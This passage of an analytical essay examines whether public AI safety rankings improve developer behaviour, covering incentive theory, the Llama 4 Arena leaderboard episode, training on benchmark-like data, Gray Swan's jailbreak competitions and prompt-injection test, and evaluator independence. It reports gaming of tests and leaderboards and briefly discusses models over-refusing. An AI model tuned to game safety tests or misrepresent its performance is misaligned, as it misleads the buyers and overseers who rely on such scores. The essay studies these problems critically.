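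The ratings also have to measure the right thing, or companies will improve something else. Chatterji, Levine and Toffel found that KLD's environmental "concern" ratings summarised past performance fairly well, and that companies with more concerns went on to have slightly more pollution and more violations. KLD's ratings of environmental "strengths" predicted neither pollution nor violations. If AI rankings are similar, a bad grade is more informative than a good one.

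The KLD research is also limited in what it can show about AI. Researchers can measure toxic emissions in pounds at hundreds of companies, but the AI Safety Index covers only nine companies and has no comparable unit of measurement. Nine companies are too few for Chatterji and Toffel's comparison, so the argument that rankings affect AI developers has to rely on analogy and on the histories of individual firms.

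### What a ranking adds to a private report

If an evaluator sends its findings only to the developer, executives can put off acting on them, because nobody outside the company knows that they have a problem or that a competitor has solved it. A private report can still contain everything a ranking does, and usually much more detail, without embarrassing anyone.

Public rankings show where a developer falls short and what other developers already do. FAR.AI particularly relies on the second kind of information, because its Minimal Standard includes only defences that other developers already run. A developer that falls short therefore can't reply that the technology doesn't exist. Alphabet's shareholders made the same kind of argument when they named four companies that had already given a board committee the job of overseeing AI.

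Sharkey and Bromley suggest several reasons a company might respond more strongly when its peers have ratings too. Customers and investors have more alternatives if they want to avoid a company with a poor rating. The company can see which competitors do well and copy them. Ratings can also change what an industry considers normal, so managers start to treat an issue as part of their job.

Their results partly support this. A company's emissions often fell as KLD rated more of its peers, but the effect depended on the company's own rating and its industry. According to Chicago Booth, the business school where Sharkey worked, companies with good or neutral ratings improved as more of their peers were rated, but companies with poor ratings did so only under some conditions. Companies that KLD didn't rate responded only in heavily regulated industries.

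That last result matters for AI. Tegmark complained to Kulp that the US regulates AI less than sandwiches. If he is right, rankings probably have little effect on developers they leave out, at least until AI is regulated more heavily. The result also suggests that rankings and regulation work better together than either would alone, which fits Tegmark's support for both.

Copying safeguards also has a limit. FAR.AI says that every weakness it found has a known defence, but that the best safeguards it tested took more than a year of steady investment. A developer that starts now takes less risk because it knows the work can succeed, but it still has to make the investment.

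### Do buyers care enough?

One objection is that buyers care more about capability and price than about safety. Tegmark's own account of the industry partly supports this, because companies would not be in such a hurry if customers were willing to wait for a safer product. The index's reviewers also found that four leading developers, including the one ranked first, had weakened earlier commitments to pause.

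The best reply is that safety can affect a sale without coming first. Suppose three models score 90, 89 and 88 on a buyer's own tests and cost about the same. The buyer gives up very little by taking the safest of the three. A hospital or a bank might exclude any model below a minimum level of safety, then choose among the rest on quality and price. Microsoft's chart supports both ways of choosing. The reply fails when one model is far ahead, because a safer choice then means giving up something the buyer really wants.

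A harder problem is that much of the harm falls on people other than the buyer. A bank has good reason to care whether its chatbot insults customers or leaks their data, but much less reason to care whether a stranger could use the same model to plan a biological attack, since choosing another supplier would barely reduce the bank's own risk. Commercial pressure is therefore likely to be weakest for the catastrophic harms that FAR.AI and the Future of Life Institute worry about most. Pressure to prevent those harms has to come mainly from governments, employees and public opinion.

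A good rating can even backfire if the audience dislikes what the rating rewards. Lewis and Carlos describe an example in *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022). In the early 1990s, KLD rated companies as generous if they gave at least 1.5% of their pretax profits to charity, hoping that the others would give more. The companies rated generous instead cut their giving by about a quarter, from an average of above 2% to about 1.5%, and the others didn't respond.

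Lewis and Carlos suspect that managers didn't want to look generous when investors expected them to maximise returns to shareholders. Something similar could happen in AI if customers took "safest" to mean "refuses the most", or if investors took it to mean "slowest to launch". Rankings that also penalise over-refusal, as the Artificial Analysis index does, reduce the first risk.

### What the view predicts

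If public rankings push developers to improve safety, we would expect developers near the bottom to change more after publication than those near the top, and to make the cheapest changes first. The effect should be stronger at companies that sell to hospitals, banks and governments than at companies that give their models away. We would also expect developers to advertise high ranks, and to start preparing for the next edition if they think they will appear in it.

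If rankings put pressure on developers, developers should also cooperate with the rankers. Tegmark told Kulp in December 2025 that the industry had begun to take the index more seriously, and that four of the five American companies now answered its survey, all except Meta. Four of the five also answered for the July 2026 edition, but this time Meta did and xAI didn't. Axios singled out the same two companies, Meta for rising in the index and xAI for falling. Answering the survey earns credit in the index, so the change in who answered may have contributed a little to both moves.

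The most convincing evidence for this view would be improvement in something the rankings don't score, such as resistance to attacks that no leaderboard uses. That would be the nearest thing in AI to a fall in emissions. Evidence against it would be low-ranked developers failing to improve while high-ranked ones reduced their efforts, as companies did with their charitable giving.

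## The view that rankings push developers to improve only what is counted

Someone can accept that rankings pressure developers and still expect little good from it. To rank higher, a developer has to improve the items the ranker counts, many of which are documents, pledges and results on well-known tests. These usually take fewer resources than the safety work they stand for, so the developer may improve them and leave most of that work undone.

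This worry has a mild and a severe version. In the mild version, a developer's score rises while the rest of its safety work stays the same. Readers get a false impression, but the developer's products are no more dangerous than before. In the severe version, the developer moves people and money out of uncounted work to raise its score, so the ranking makes its products more dangerous.

### Paying for one task at the expense of another

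The best support for the severe version comes from economics. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modelled an employer who wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. Their main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. In the model both sides can be right, because a bonus affects both how hard a worker tries and how they divide their effort between tasks.

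The worker divides effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one. Each extra hour of work is more tiring than the last, whichever task it goes to. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus, α, for each unit of measured performance. When the employer raises α, the worker spends more time on the measured task. An hour on the unmeasured task then becomes more tiring, so the worker does less of it.

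For an employer who can't measure the second task at all, the best bonus is

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

B₁ and B₂ measure how much the employer gains from a little more measured and unmeasured work, respectively. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task gets more tiring as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ measures how much more tiring one task becomes when the worker does more of the other. The denominator makes the bonus smaller when measurements are noisy (σ²) and the worker dislikes risk (r).

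The numerator is the value of an extra unit of measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured work lost for each extra unit of measured work. Suppose unmeasured work is worth twice as much per unit, and each extra unit of measured work displaces half a unit of it. The gain and loss cancel out, so the best bonus is zero, even if the measured work is useful and the measurements are perfect. Holmstrom and Milgrom use similar reasoning to explain why homeowners rarely offer builders a bonus for finishing on time. The builder would hurry and work with less care and attention to detail, which are hard to write into a contract.

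In AI, the developer is the worker, and the buyers, journalists and officials who read a ranking are together the employer. Suppose a developer has 20 safety staff, all fully occupied, and its executives move six of them to policy documents and public tests to raise its score in a ranking. The score goes up, but the other 14 now have to do all the work that the ranking doesn't measure, such as protecting the company's models from theft.

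This result depends on several assumptions, some of which fit AI developers better than others. One is that the tasks compete for the same limited effort. A company that can hire six more people doesn't need to move anyone off other work, but experienced safety researchers are scarce, and a company may not be able to hire them quickly even if it has the money.

The argument also assumes that work on one task doesn't make the other easier. If it does, C₁₂ is negative and the conclusion reverses, so rewarding the measured task becomes more worthwhile. This could easily happen in AI safety. For example, a company that publishes a numerical danger threshold in its safety framework needs a test for whether a model has reached it, and its researchers can then use that test for their own purposes.

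Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that the worker would do some of the unmeasured task without a bonus, as a conscientious teacher would. A developer that does almost no uncounted safety work has little of it to cut. The severe version is therefore a bigger concern for the companies at the top of the AI Safety Index than for those at the bottom, where reviewers found little safety work of any kind.

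Finally, an employer can reduce a harmful bonus, but a ranker doesn't control how strongly its readers reward a high rank. It can only decide what to count. If readers don't care about the ranking, it gives developers no reason to distort their work or to improve it.

### How law schools responded

The best-known study of organisations under a public ranking, *Rankings and Reactivity* (Espeland and Sauder, 2007), used interviews with law school staff to examine how the annual *U.S. News & World Report* ranking affected American law schools. The ranking combined several known components, including students' admission test scores, graduates' employment and each school's reputation among lawyers and academics.

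Administrators broke their school's rank down into these components, worked out which ones they could control, and set targets for them. Some schools moved scholarship money from applicants who needed it to applicants with high test scores. Some put weaker applicants into part-time programmes, because the magazine counted only full-time students' scores. Schools also gave temporary jobs to their unemployed graduates and sent glossy brochures to the people who rated their reputations.

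The scholarships fit the severe version, since schools used money to improve their rank that would otherwise have gone to poorer applicants. The part-time programmes fit the mild version, since a school could use them to raise its average test score without admitting any stronger students.

The law schools' response depended on applicants taking the ranking seriously and on administrators being able to analyze its formula. A school that fell a few places could expect weaker applicants the following year, which would hurt its next rank. Model leaderboards have similarly analyzable formulas, but the AI Safety Index lets reviewers choose their own weights, and no AI safety ranking is known to influence customers as strongly as *U.S. News* influenced applicants. The interviews show that schools used these tactics, but they don't show how much worse teaching became.

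### What a better score costs on the AI Safety Index

A rough calculation shows where improving one indicator would raise a developer's score on the AI Safety Index the most. It assumes that reviewers weight every indicator in a domain equally, though they don't have to. Raising one indicator from F (0) to A (4.0) in a domain with *n* indicators then adds 4/(6*n*) points to the overall score.

The Future of Life Institute supplies the indicators in this table. The costs are rough guesses.

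| Change | Domain and number of indicators | Gain from F to A | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the institute's survey | Information Sharing (10) | 0.067 | A few weeks of staff time |
| Publish the model's standing instructions | Information Sharing (10) | 0.067 | Little money, some loss of secrecy |
| Do well on one public safety test | Current Harms (9) | 0.074 | Some weeks of extra training and testing |
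| Run a trial of how much the model helps people cause harm | Risk Assessment (6) | 0.111 | Months of work with human participants |
| Give safety legal priority over profit | Governance and Accountability (4) | 0.167 | A lasting limit on what owners and managers can do |
| Produce a credible plan for controlling AI that exceeds human abilities | Existential Safety (4) | 0.167 | Years of research that may fail |

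The plan for controlling advanced AI adds two and a half times as much to the score as the survey does, but it takes far more than two and a half times the work. If the survey takes one person two weeks and the plan takes 20 researchers a year, or about 1,000 weeks of work, the survey adds around 200 times as many points per week of work. A company that cared only about its score would start with the survey.

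Companies' behavior so far is consistent with this view. Five of the nine answered the survey for the July 2026 edition, but none had run a trial to measure the harmful help people could get from the flagship model the institute assessed. One reviewer called this gap "a big threat vector". Companies may have skipped the trials for reasons unrelated to the index.

A developer can climb the table fastest by improving its test results. If xAI, in seventh place with 0.65, had an F on all four of the outside tests in Current Harms and raised each one to an A, its score would rise by about 0.30, to about 0.95. It would overtake Alibaba Cloud (0.87) and Z.ai (0.88) without changing its governance, safety framework or plans for more powerful models.

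If xAI already had a D on each test, though, it would gain only about 0.22 and end up just below Z.ai. Reviewers don't grade indicators separately, so its actual starting point is unknown. The real gain would probably be smaller than the calculation suggests, because reports of sexual images made with xAI's chatbot contributed a lot to its F for the whole domain, and better test results wouldn't have changed those reports. Several reviewers also thought that high test scores could coexist with serious harm, and the institute reports a view that passing the tests shows only "basic functionality".

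### Different ways to raise a score

A company can publish a document and not act on it. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper, but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and for other cases of suppressing dissent. They saw similar gaps between policy and record at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud. A ranker who read only the policies would have been too generous, though the gaps don't show that any of the four companies wrote its policy to please a ranker.

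*Signing a pledge* can take even less effort, since other people have already written it. The institute reports that the four companies without a safety framework got some credit in that domain for signing safety commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as "generic and used only as a reference". Some pledges are more demanding. The index also gives credit for endorsing a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely, and a company that endorsed this sincerely would have to give up a large part of its plans.

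*Answering the survey* is the least worrying of these, because a company that answers only for the credit still gives the institute the information it wanted. However, the company may describe itself too favorably, and the institute can't check most of the answers.

A developer who knows which types of request a leaderboard tests can collect similar ones and train its model to refuse them. Most safety tests seem to allow this. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety tests and found that 170 covered only risks that researchers already knew about, with triggers fixed in advance. In 166, the main or only result was a pass rate. A model trained this way may do no better on a danger that the test's designers didn't think of.

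Yu and colleagues' figures for Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, show how poorly a score can reflect everyday use. In one test, the model refused 97.8% of self-harm requests and 84.8% of requests for sexual content. In a collection of real conversations, self-harm requests made up about 0.05% of the total and requests for sexual content about 5.9%. If a ranker averages the two categories equally, raising the refusal rate by one percentage point in either category improves the score by the same amount. Among 100,000 real requests, though, that increase would stop about 59 answers in the sexual category and about half an answer in the self-harm category. An answer about self-harm could be much more damaging, so developers shouldn't set priorities by frequency alone. But a plain average of refusal rates takes no account of how common a request is or how much harm the answer could do.

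A developer can also *submit a favourable version of its model*. The ranker then tests a different version from the one the public uses, so even an accurate test misleads readers. This tactic has the best-documented example, although that example comes from a ranking of capability rather than safety.

### Llama 4 and the Arena leaderboard

Arena, called Chatbot Arena and LMArena in 2025, ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, sees replies from two unnamed models and picks the better one. Arena estimates each model's score from millions of these comparisons with a Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that gives more credit for beating a strong opponent than a weak one.

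Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. The launch announcement, reproduced in the programmer Simon Willison's *Llama 4*, said that "an experimental chat version" of the Maverick model had scored 1417 on Arena. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), that version ranked second but fell to fifth when Arena adjusted the scores for length and formatting.

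After users raised questions, Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. That version's replies were longer and more heavily formatted than usual, with frequent emoticons. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). A few days later, The Decoder reported that the standard version, which Meta had released for download, ranked 32nd on Arena.

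Meta had disclosed that the version was experimental, and its head of generative AI denied that the company had trained on test sets. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time of the release, later told the *Financial Times* that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different tests. The drop in score was also smaller than the fall from second to 32nd suggests, because many models on the leaderboard had nearly the same score.

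In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined contests they had collected between January and March 2025, before the launch. They identified 27 private versions that Meta was testing on the main leaderboard and another 16 on the leaderboard for models that handle images. Developers could test several versions anonymously, see the scores and publish only the one they preferred. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this in the paper.

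Choosing the best of many scores can raise a developer's result in two ways, one of which is luck. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model, which scored 1069 and 1052, each with a margin of error of about 20 points either way. Four other models ranked between them. If that is the usual 95% margin, the random error has a standard deviation of about 10 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. New votes after the launch would gradually remove this advantage.

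The other way is to find a version that voters really prefer. Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1097 and 1059 with nine models in between, although the margins of error overlapped here too. New votes won't erase a lead that comes from a real preference. The ranking can still mislead if the public doesn't get the version that won, or if voters' preferences don't match what the reader cares about.

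The size of the advantage is in dispute. Singh and colleagues' simulation is a poor guide, since the paper reports a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the researchers chose the spread of scores in the simulation themselves. LMArena estimates that the gain from luck is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it falls to zero as more votes come in. It also argues that helping developers find their best model is good.

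Singh and colleagues did a second experiment that comes closer to the argument about neglected work. They trained versions of a model on the same amount of data but varied the share that came from Arena. As that share increased from none to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test that resembles Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the result may not carry over to live voting. That is a reasonable objection to the size of the effect on Arena, but the experiment still shows that a developer can greatly improve a model's results on one test while barely improving its performance on other tasks.

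Arena has since tightened its rules. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 2026, requires a developer that offers a model on the site before its general release to confirm in writing that it will release the same model. If the two differ, Arena takes the model off the leaderboard until it can test the public one. Scores based on votes from before a release stay marked as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. In its first reply to the paper, Arena had planned to mark scores this way only for developers who had tested more than ten versions in parallel. It now also keeps a public list of the models it has retired.

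Arena didn't adopt the paper's two strictest proposals, which were to publish every private score and to cap the number of versions a developer can test privately at once, perhaps at three. Developers can still test several versions, see the results privately and withdraw a model before its public release. The new rules deal well with luck and with switching models after the test, but they do much less to prevent a developer from tuning its real product to voters' tastes.

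### Has this happened with a safety ranking?

No comparable case seems to have been documented for a safety ranking. Yu and colleagues warn that fixed measures encourage gaming, but they base this warning about incentives on the design of the tests rather than on a developer's conduct.

This may be because safety rankings are newer than Arena and, so far, a high place is probably worth less to a developer. It may also be because selective optimisation is hard to detect from outside. Meta's case came to light because anyone could download the standard version and compare it with the one on the leaderboard. A developer that trains a closed model on public safety tests leaves no such evidence, and its rank would look the same as one earned through general improvement.

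Switching versions may be harder on some safety leaderboards. Artificial Analysis, for example, tests closed models through their developers' own services, so a developer would have to change what its customers get, at least for a while. Company scorecards, however, rely on what companies write about themselves, and a company's practice can differ from its written policy indefinitely.

### How rankers try to prevent it

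Rankers have designed some of their tests with these problems in mind. Gray Swan keeps its questions private. It also runs public competitions in which people try to get unnamed models to misbehave, and then uses the attacks they find to test models, so a developer that has trained its model against last year's attacks will still face new ones. It has run 19 of these competitions since September 2024. In the latest, in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded.

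Private questions offer less protection than they seem to, because a ranker has to send them to the model. Singh and colleagues point out that a developer whose own service answers Arena's requests can collect every one of them. A developer could collect the questions from a private safety test in the same way, unless the ranker runs the model itself or the developer agrees not to keep the requests. The developer also knows the general subject of the test. If a ranker says its test measures whether models help with chemical weapons, the developer can train on that subject without seeing a question.

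Anonymous testing stops participants from being lenient towards a company they like, but it doesn't prevent developers from optimising only for what a ranking measures. On Arena, for example, voters didn't know which models they were comparing, and Meta's experimental version still did well.

The Artificial Analysis index includes harmless requests, so a developer can't raise a model's score simply by training it to refuse whenever a dangerous subject comes up. Because four of the index's five tests are public, a developer could still train on both the harmful and the harmless requests. But learning to distinguish a poisoner's request from a worried parent's is useful, at least if the model can also do it outside the test.

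Changing the questions regularly makes them harder to prepare for, but it also makes results harder to compare over time. The Future of Life Institute has kept its indicators mostly stable so that readers can follow each company's progress between editions. Companies therefore know roughly what the next edition will count. The institute's reviewers provide some protection against this kind of preparation, because a company can't calculate how much a new policy will improve its score when each reviewer can decide that the policy is worth very little.

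Defenders can also say that many counted items are worth improving for their own sake. A model that refuses to help with nerve agents is safer in that respect, whatever its developer's motives. Employees can use a whistleblowing policy even if the company wrote it for the credit, and journalists can report any breach of it. This is a good answer to the mild version of the worry, as long as readers don't take a high score as evidence about everything else. It doesn't answer the severe version, in which the company neglects something more important to make the improvement.

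In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the others to someone else, so that a bonus for the measured tasks doesn't draw effort away from the rest. A developer could partly address the problem in the same way, by having its policy staff handle surveys and disclosures so that its researchers don't have to. This would help only if executives didn't then move money from the researchers to the policy staff.

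### Evidence that would support this view

If developers mainly improve what rankers count, their scores should rise fastest on public tests and on items that are easy to satisfy. When a ranker replaces a public test with a new test for the same danger, the developers that had gained most on the old test should lose much of their advantage. Developers should also respond when a ranker changes what it counts. The AI Safety Index added indicators on safety incidents and military use in July 2026. If this view is right, companies will probably publish more about both before the next edition, whether or not their conduct changes.

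Some of these predictions also fit the more hopeful view, since a developer that sincerely wanted to improve might start with whatever was cheap. The two views make different predictions about work that no ranker scores. Security against model theft would be a good test, because the AI Safety Index doesn't count what companies spend on it. If developers that climbed the rankings had also improved their security, the counted and uncounted work would seem to support each other. Unchanged security would favour the mild version of the worry, while cuts to security staff would be evidence for the severe one, especially if the money had gone into work that raised the companies' scores. For now, developers disclose too little about security for an outsider to make the comparison.

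## The view that the rankers lack independence or neutral standards

Some critics argue that a low rank carries little authority because the people behind it have their own opinions, funders and blind spots. These critics reject an assumption shared by the two views described so far, which treat a low rank as information about safety and disagree about what a developer does next. A developer who agrees with the critics can feel justified in ignoring a bad grade.

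A ranker's bias can raise or lower every company's grade together, which misleads readers who want to know whether the industry is safe but not those choosing between vendors. Bias can also favour some companies over others, which changes their order in the ranking.

### Standards that take a side

The Future of Life Institute campaigns against building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. One of the 37 indicators in its AI Safety Index is whether a company has endorsed the October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on building it. A company that thinks superintelligence is worth building therefore loses credit for disagreeing with the organisation that grades it.

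That indicator has little effect by itself. With equal weights, it can change the overall score by about 0.067 points, as much as answering the institute's survey can. If none of the nine companies has endorsed the statement, it lowers all their scores by the same amount.

But the institute's outlook shapes more than one indicator. Two others in the same domain cover whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks and how the company engages with proposed safety laws. The whole Existential Safety domain, a sixth of the overall score, is based on the premise that companies should already be planning to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The institute acknowledges that leading governance frameworks don't explicitly address this, and defends the domain by citing AI researchers who consider such planning urgent. Someone who thinks the danger is remote would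 say this domain measures agreement with the institute.

One way to test the charge is to recalculate the average grades without the disputed domains. The table shows the average of the published letter grades for July 2026, first for all six domains, then without Existential Safety, and then without either Existential Safety or Information Sharing.

| Company | All six domains | Without Existential Safety | Without either domain |
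|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.55 | 2.80 | 2.68 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.26 | 2.15 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.95 | 2.14 | 2.00 |
| Meta | 1.05 | 1.26 | 1.25 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Z.ai | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| xAI | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Mistral | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.00 |

The companies rank in the same order in all three columns, though only the published scores, which are finer than the letter grades, put Z.ai ahead of Alibaba Cloud. Removing Existential Safety raises every company's average, because no company has a lower grade in any other domain. So this charge mostly concerns the level of the grades. A reader who rejects the institute's view of superintelligence has some reason to think Anthropic deserves better than a C+, but little reason to think Mistral is safer than Anthropic.

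The calculation can't rule out that reviewers carried the same outlook into the other four domains. The institute replies that its staff only gather the evidence, while outside experts do the grading. It also publishes its method, the grading sheets and the companies' survey answers, so a critic can grade the same evidence differently.

This is a good reply to the suspicion that staff adjust the scores, but a weaker defence of the panel's neutrality, because the institute chooses both the reviewers and the indicators. David Krueger, one of the seven reviewers, initiated a well-known public statement on AI risk, and another, Sneha Revanur, runs a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Neither is a financial conflict, and it would be hard to find an AI safety expert with no opinion on the subject. Still, the institute drew its panel from universities and nonprofits, so probably few of the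 reviewers would have defended current practice as adequate.

The reviewers have different priorities, though. One complained that companies define dangerous capabilities too narrowly and that their focus is "out of touch with the reality of risks (including death)". Another argued that the largest harms so far, such as suicides and cyberattacks, happened when a model too readily did what its user wanted. Both seem at least as worried about present harms as about superintelligence.

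Artificial Analysis avoids much of this argument by testing only for harms that almost everyone condemns. That choice is also a judgement, and it could affect the ranking, because a developer that has worked hard to prevent manipulation or protect privacy gets no credit for it.

### Money and staff ties

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman has made the most detailed criticism of evaluators' independence. He criticises the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that Transluce's *Governance* page describes as a network for setting standards. Transluce, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, founded and chairs the forum. His criticism is mainly about organisations that investigate particular models or companies rather than publish rankings, but it applies equally to any ranker with similar funders and staff.

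*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes a circular structure in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Many of the charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use money and careers to do the most good and that has paid for much of the research on AI catastrophe. As an example of staff moving between these groups, the chief executive of Guidelight, a member of the forum, previously worked at OpenAI, at an effective altruist funder and at two research organisations that effective altruists had funded.

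Bak-Coleman proposes a test that METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models for dangerous abilities, uses for its own staff. The test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew about the tie would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Bak-Coleman asks how readers would feel about an evaluator of oil companies whose money came from a charity funded by oil investors, but doesn't accuse individuals of dishonesty.

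The second part, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), examines AEF-1, the forum's standard for independent evaluations, and finds several gaps:

- The standard asks whether evaluation staff work for the company or its direct competitors at the time of the evaluation. It doesn't ask about recent jobs, past consulting or pending offers. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors about the previous 48 months.
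- It bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but doesn't expressly bar a competitor from doing so.
- It doesn't deal with the evaluator's hope of being invited back, which could discourage harsh findings.
- It lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

Bak-Coleman gives real cases for the first two. One of the people who assessed Anthropic for METR before the company's planned share listing was discussing a job there, and METR could still answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman links to the disclosures in METR's own report, so METR appears to have told its readers more than the standard required. In the second case, OpenAI announced in November 2026 that Goodfire, in which Anthropic had invested in 2025, would be one of its embedded assessors. The standard would require Goodfire to disclose that stake if Anthropic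 still holds it, but wouldn't rule out the arrangement. It isn't clear from the announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

These cases show opportunities for bias, though none shows that a tie changed a finding. That limits the criticism but doesn't answer Bak-Coleman's point about trust, since outsiders can rarely tell whether a finding would have been different without the tie.

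The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) rules out evaluators that frontier AI companies own or govern, or that do other significant business with those companies. It also rules out payments that depend on the findings, and requires evaluators to disclose and reduce other conflicts of interest. These conditions address companies' direct influence but do less about gifts from their staff or investors.

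Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that 6% of its 2025 revenue came from OpenAI employees and 32% from Anthropic employees. All of this money came as unrestricted donations, and none came from the companies themselves. Transluce holds no shares in AI developers and bars staff from evaluating a developer in which they have a significant financial interest. It had carried out no paid evaluations when it last updated the policy in November 2026.

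The policy is unusually open, and it shows that employees of two developers supplied 38% of Transluce's revenue. It counts only people who worked for a developer when they gave, so the figure excludes any gifts from former employees and outside investors. Much of an Anthropic employee's wealth may be in Anthropic shares, so a damaging report on the company could reduce what its employees can give the following year. Anthropic employees gave much more than OpenAI employees, so any bias from this source would probably favour Anthropic over OpenAI.

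Political attacks on evaluators have focused on some of the same ties. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives think existing safety groups are too close to the top companies. Critics pointed out that one of the lead outside investigators of an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR, which investigated the incident, replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended and that METR takes no money from frontier developers. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and that the companies' former employees are well qualified to assess their models.

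Critics use the phrase "ties to effective altruism" for two different worries, each of which needs its own evidence. One is that the movement's fear of catastrophe makes evaluators too harsh on everyone who builds powerful AI, which would make grades too low overall. The other is that evaluators go easy on companies where their friends work or their donors hold shares, which would put the companies in the wrong order.

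The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the AI Safety Index, has ties to two of the companies it grades. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the institute, led a large early investment in Anthropic in 2021, and Anthropic ranks first. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, was an early supporter of the institute, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), but xAI has an F.

Only a lot of favouritism could account for Anthropic's 0.38-point lead over OpenAI. If every reviewer had raised Anthropic's grade by one step in every domain, such as from a C+ to a B-, its score would have risen by about 0.33 points, so Anthropic would still be narrowly ahead without the increase. The reviewers also criticised Anthropic sharply. One wrote that its retreat on pausing had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

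### Rankers with products and partners

Commercial rankers have a more ordinary conflict of interest because they sell to the industry they rank. Gray Swan publishes an independence policy with the methods for its Frontier Hazard Tracker. The tracker also includes at least one system that seems to carry the firm's own product. On 2 December 2026, Gray Swan added results for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL with the label "Gray Swan Cygnet". The results are from its prompt injection test, which measures whether hidden instructions can hijack a model.

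Readers can see the connection from the label, and a security firm has good reason to show that its product works. But Gray Swan wrote the test and benefits if the protected system does well, and because it keeps the questions private, nobody outside the firm can check whether the product was built with that test in mind. If it was, the ranking order could change, although only for systems that carry the product. Gray Swan could largely solve the problem by listing those systems in a separate table or having another firm test them.

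Nvidia and Microsoft helped Artificial Analysis draw up its list of risks, and both make models. So do at least four of the list's supporters: AI21, NAVER, Nous Research and Reflection. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta aren't among the named partners. A partner whose models handle a risk badly could try to keep that risk off the list to improve its ranking. There is no sign that anyone did this, and almost anybody's list would include the harms in the first version. That danger will grow when Artificial Analysis expands into bias and manipulation, where the right answer is more open to argument.

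Developers also influence rankings by supplying some of the tests. HELM Safety uses a set of attacks that Anthropic collected, and the Artificial Analysis index uses Meta's CyberSecEval. Abdu and Jacobs argue in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* that evaluations look like neutral measurements even though AI companies play a leading part in designing and marketing them. Using several developers' tests in one ranking reduces the advantage any one developer gets, but it doesn't help developers that have never published a test.

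### Whose documents get read

The AI Safety Index relies on published documents, which favours companies that publish a lot, in English, on subjects that American and European rules have made familiar. The Future of Life Institute concedes in its grading sheets that comparing Chinese and American companies fairly is "challenging", and it gives reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation.

According to the guide, binding national rules affect Chinese companies' behaviour most. These rules require companies to register their algorithms, assess a model's security before launch, label AI-generated content and make models refuse certain requests. Penalties include fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, removal from app stores and loss of a licence. Many technical standards are officially voluntary, but companies have to follow them in practice because regulators use them to judge compliance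 with the binding rules. Local rules mostly offer incentives such as subsidies. Draft rules have no legal force, though companies often start adapting to them early.

The guide suggests that Chinese companies make fewer voluntary commitments partly because of this system. If a Chinese developer filed a safety assessment with a regulator and published nothing, while an American developer did similar work and published a system card, the American company would get more credit.

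The reviewers weren't much impressed by compliance alone. In its recommendations for Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, the institute writes that each company's rating "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership". It also describes leaving everything to government guidance as "complete passivity" in the face of highly advanced AI. A Chinese company could reply that a regulator with the power to shut down a service is a better safeguard than a policy the company wrote itself, especially since four leading American developers have weakened their own pledges to pause. The reviewers' best answer is that the rules in the guide seem to cover mostly content, data and labelling, and a company can obey all of them without any plan for what to do if it loses control of a model.

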